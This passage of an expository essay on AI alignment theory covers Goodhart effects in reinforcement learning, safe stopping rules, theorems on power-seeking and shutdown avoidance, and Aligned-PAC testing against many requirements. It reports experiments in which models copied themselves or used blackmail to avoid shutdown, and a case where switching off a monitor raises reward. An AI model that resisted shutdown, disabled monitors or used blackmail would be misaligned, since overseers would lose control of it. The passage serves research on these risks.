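In small reinforcement learning problems, a developer can sometimes find a safe stopping point without knowing the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. The policy starts inside the solid, and training moves it in the direction of the proxy reward. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, both rewards rise. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and this change of direction may lower the true reward.

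Suppose the developer knows that the two reward directions differ by at most an angle $\theta$, and training is now moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, training is moving at an angle $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward's direction, so the true reward could start to fall once this sum exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so it is largest when training moves in the proxy's direction. The developer should therefore stop when this gain drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum, which is half the maximum if $\theta$ is 30 degrees.

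Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in simple artificial environments, such as small grids. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. With it, this never happened. But the rule is cautious, and stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment.

These results qualify the claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A developer who can bound the angle can find a safe place to stop, and expert judgements of the true reward can help estimate the angle. If the bound is wrong, the stopping point is no longer guaranteed to be safe. A reliable bound would be much harder to get for a chatbot with millions of users, whose interests nobody can write down as a reward function.

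Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a rule that requires less knowledge: optimise the proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, where people may notice decline even if they can't measure it exactly. With an AI system, the rule works only if the system lets people switch it off, and it can't prevent a disaster that happens before anyone notices a decline.

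Whether optimisation makes the world worse also depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the world's value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends with $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss if happiness and beauty both started at 3, for a total of 6, but a gain if both started at 2, for a total of 4.

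The example bears on a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising a proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. They concluded that this can cause arbitrarily large harm, but Neth points out that the harm depends on how low that level is. Their condition also excludes any goal that limits how bad things can get. Neth proposes a different condition, that the present state is better than any state in which some neglected feature is at its minimum. If this holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves the world worse off than before.

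### Limiting optimisation on purpose

The remedy Maier and colleagues propose seems to conflict with their diagnosis. Stopping training early usually leaves a larger shortfall on the training objective, and restricting the network's capacity can add approximation error. A developer who follows their advice may therefore deliberately produce a model that is further from what the OSA assumes.

The two parts are compatible if the aim is to protect the real goal $G$, even if that makes the loss worse. In the example with 1,000 policies, trying all of them finds the exact maximiser of the proxy, which has a value of −10. Trying only ten produces a value of 0.80, although the proxy score falls far short of the best. Misspecification is enough to cause the disaster, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the OSA being false.

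The failure of the OSA plays a smaller part in the argument. With finite data, the empirical objective is itself a proxy that training can over-optimize. A developer can't assume that a model will obey a safety rule just because the objective contains one. Neither problem shows that less training is safer in general, because the model may need more training, or more varied data, before it follows the rule reliably.

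Which network the developer restricts also matters. Karwowski and colleagues summarise experiments by Gao and colleagues in which language models were trained against a learned reward model, then evaluated on the standard from which the reward model had been learned. Performance on that standard followed a Goodhart curve, which was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data. A developer can therefore limit how hard the language model optimises while giving more capacity to the reward model that scores it.

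Goldilocks' Law, a theorem by Marklund and colleagues, gives some mathematical support for moderation. The agent starts from harmless default policies and is penalised for moving away from them. If some of these defaults are really better than others, even a little information about the designer's preferences is enough for some proxy and some level of optimisation to beat doing nothing. The theorem doesn't give the level, and neither do Maier and colleagues. A designer who can't locate the breaking point can't be sure that a particular limit is on the safe side of it.

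### Power-seeking without optimal policies

The first theorems on instrumental convergence applied only to optimal policies, which training rarely produces in complex environments. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alex Turner and colleagues studied agents with randomly chosen reward functions. Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and then enter one of three rooms. If the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The optimal policy therefore keeps the robot on in 75 per cent of cases.

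*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. Roughly, it requires only that when someone swaps the rewards between outcomes, the agent's choice moves with them. A robot that always ends up with the second-best outcome, or even the worst, also stays on in 75 per cent of cases, so falling short of the optimum isn't enough to remove the tendency. But a robot that lets people switch it off whatever the rewards are doesn't meet the condition, so the theorem leaves open whether developers could train one.

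Krakovna and Kramár (2023) studied how training affects whether an agent avoids being shut down. They assumed that the agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received, then faces a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that it is likely to do so. Training in their model doesn't determine which goal the agent has, much as the original CoinRun levels didn't determine whether the agent should seek the coin or the wall.

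All these results count possible rewards or goals, but training doesn't make them all equally likely. If developers reward a model for accepting shutdown in thousands of varied situations, it is likely to learn goals very different from a random sample. Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems don't show that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question the related claim that a rational agent will protect its current goals. In their view, an agent that gives up a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it still has, so instrumental rationality alone gives it no reason to prevent the change.

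Maier and colleagues rely on selection by training as well as on these theorems. They argue that restrictions block some high-scoring actions, so strong optimisation favours models that resist restrictions. This is true only where resistance raises the score. If a model is trained on tasks where switching off the monitor lets it finish more work, and nothing lowers its reward for doing so, training will tend to reinforce that behaviour. If no training task offers such an opportunity, or if the reward reliably penalises taking it, training does not directly reinforce resistance, though the model may still generalise badly to new situations.

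They also cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that current models can behave this way in scenarios built to test for it, but not that the behaviour grows steadily with optimisation, which the case for a general limit requires.

### Many requirements instead of one minimum

A developer can also aim for acceptable loss on many requirements instead of the minimum of a single loss. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent what the developer wants as a large collection of requirements, each consisting of a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold below which the average loss is acceptable. They call this approach Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well a model trained on a sample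 will do on new examples.

The main example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. On a wide, empty road, people drive slightly to the left or right for no particular reason, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting these variations better. Dangerous obstacles are so rare that responding worse to them hardly raises the average. If imitation loss and collisions in dangerous situations have separate requirements, the imitation loss only has to fall below its threshold, and lowering it further can't compensate for too many collisions.

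The developer trains the model on some of the requirements and wants to know whether it also meets the others. For a requirement $t$ with average loss $r_t$ and threshold $\tau_t$, the violation is zero if the model meets the threshold and $(r_t - \tau_t)^2$ if it doesn't. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements.

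The first validation theorem tells the developer how much testing is enough to estimate this gap. Draw $N$ fresh requirements from the population and $N$ times from the training requirements, and test each on $k$ new examples, with

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the estimated gap is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples for each. Including the same number of draws from the training requirements, the total is 70,120 examples.

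The proof allows an error of 0.05 for each of the two averages. Half of this comes from testing only a sample of the requirements. The other half is a bias from estimating each loss with only 10 examples. These estimates are rough, and squaring turns some of their random variation into apparent violations. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias, so the developer also needs more examples for each requirement.

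A test with an accuracy of 0.1 can miss large violations, because the violations are squared. Suppose a model meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold of nearly every other requirement by 0.3, for instance by making mistakes in 35 per cent of cases where 5 per cent is acceptable. Its gap is about 0.09, which the test might not distinguish from zero. Under the same theorem, an accuracy of 0.01 needs about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples in all. A second theorem gives a method whose total number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$.

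Like the held-out test for a single objective, the guarantee applies only to a model chosen before the test. It also requires that all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and that the fresh requirements be independent draws from the population that matters. A small gap alone is not evidence of good behaviour, because a model that violates the training requirements and the others equally badly has a gap of zero. The developer must also check that violations of the training requirements are small.

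Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also offer a pass-or-fail test that needs fewer examples. The developer draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples for each, and accepts it only if its measured loss is within the threshold on all 60. A model whose true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 10 per cent of all requirements would pass with a probability of at most 5 per cent. The test takes 2,100 examples in total. A good model may also fail if its true losses are close to the thresholds.

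Thresholds also mean that training need not minimise any loss exactly. Suppose some model in the hypothesis class meets every requirement with 0.1 to spare, and for any weighting of the requirements, the learning algorithm gets within 0.04 of the lowest possible weighted loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a developer can then meet all the training requirements by training repeatedly, giving more weight each time to those the models have failed, and choosing at random among the resulting models. However, for 100 requirements and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 68,000 rounds of training.

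The hardest part is choosing the requirements. A list of thousands may be mostly near-duplicates and leave out something important, and if an AI system writes the list, it may overlook the same things as the model under test. The validation theorems also control averages or shares, so, like a small average error, they can allow a rare but serious failure. A model that fails only one requirement in a thousand would very probably pass the test with 60 draws, even if that requirement was to let people switch it off. A developer can test such a requirement separately every time, but the result covers only the situations tested.
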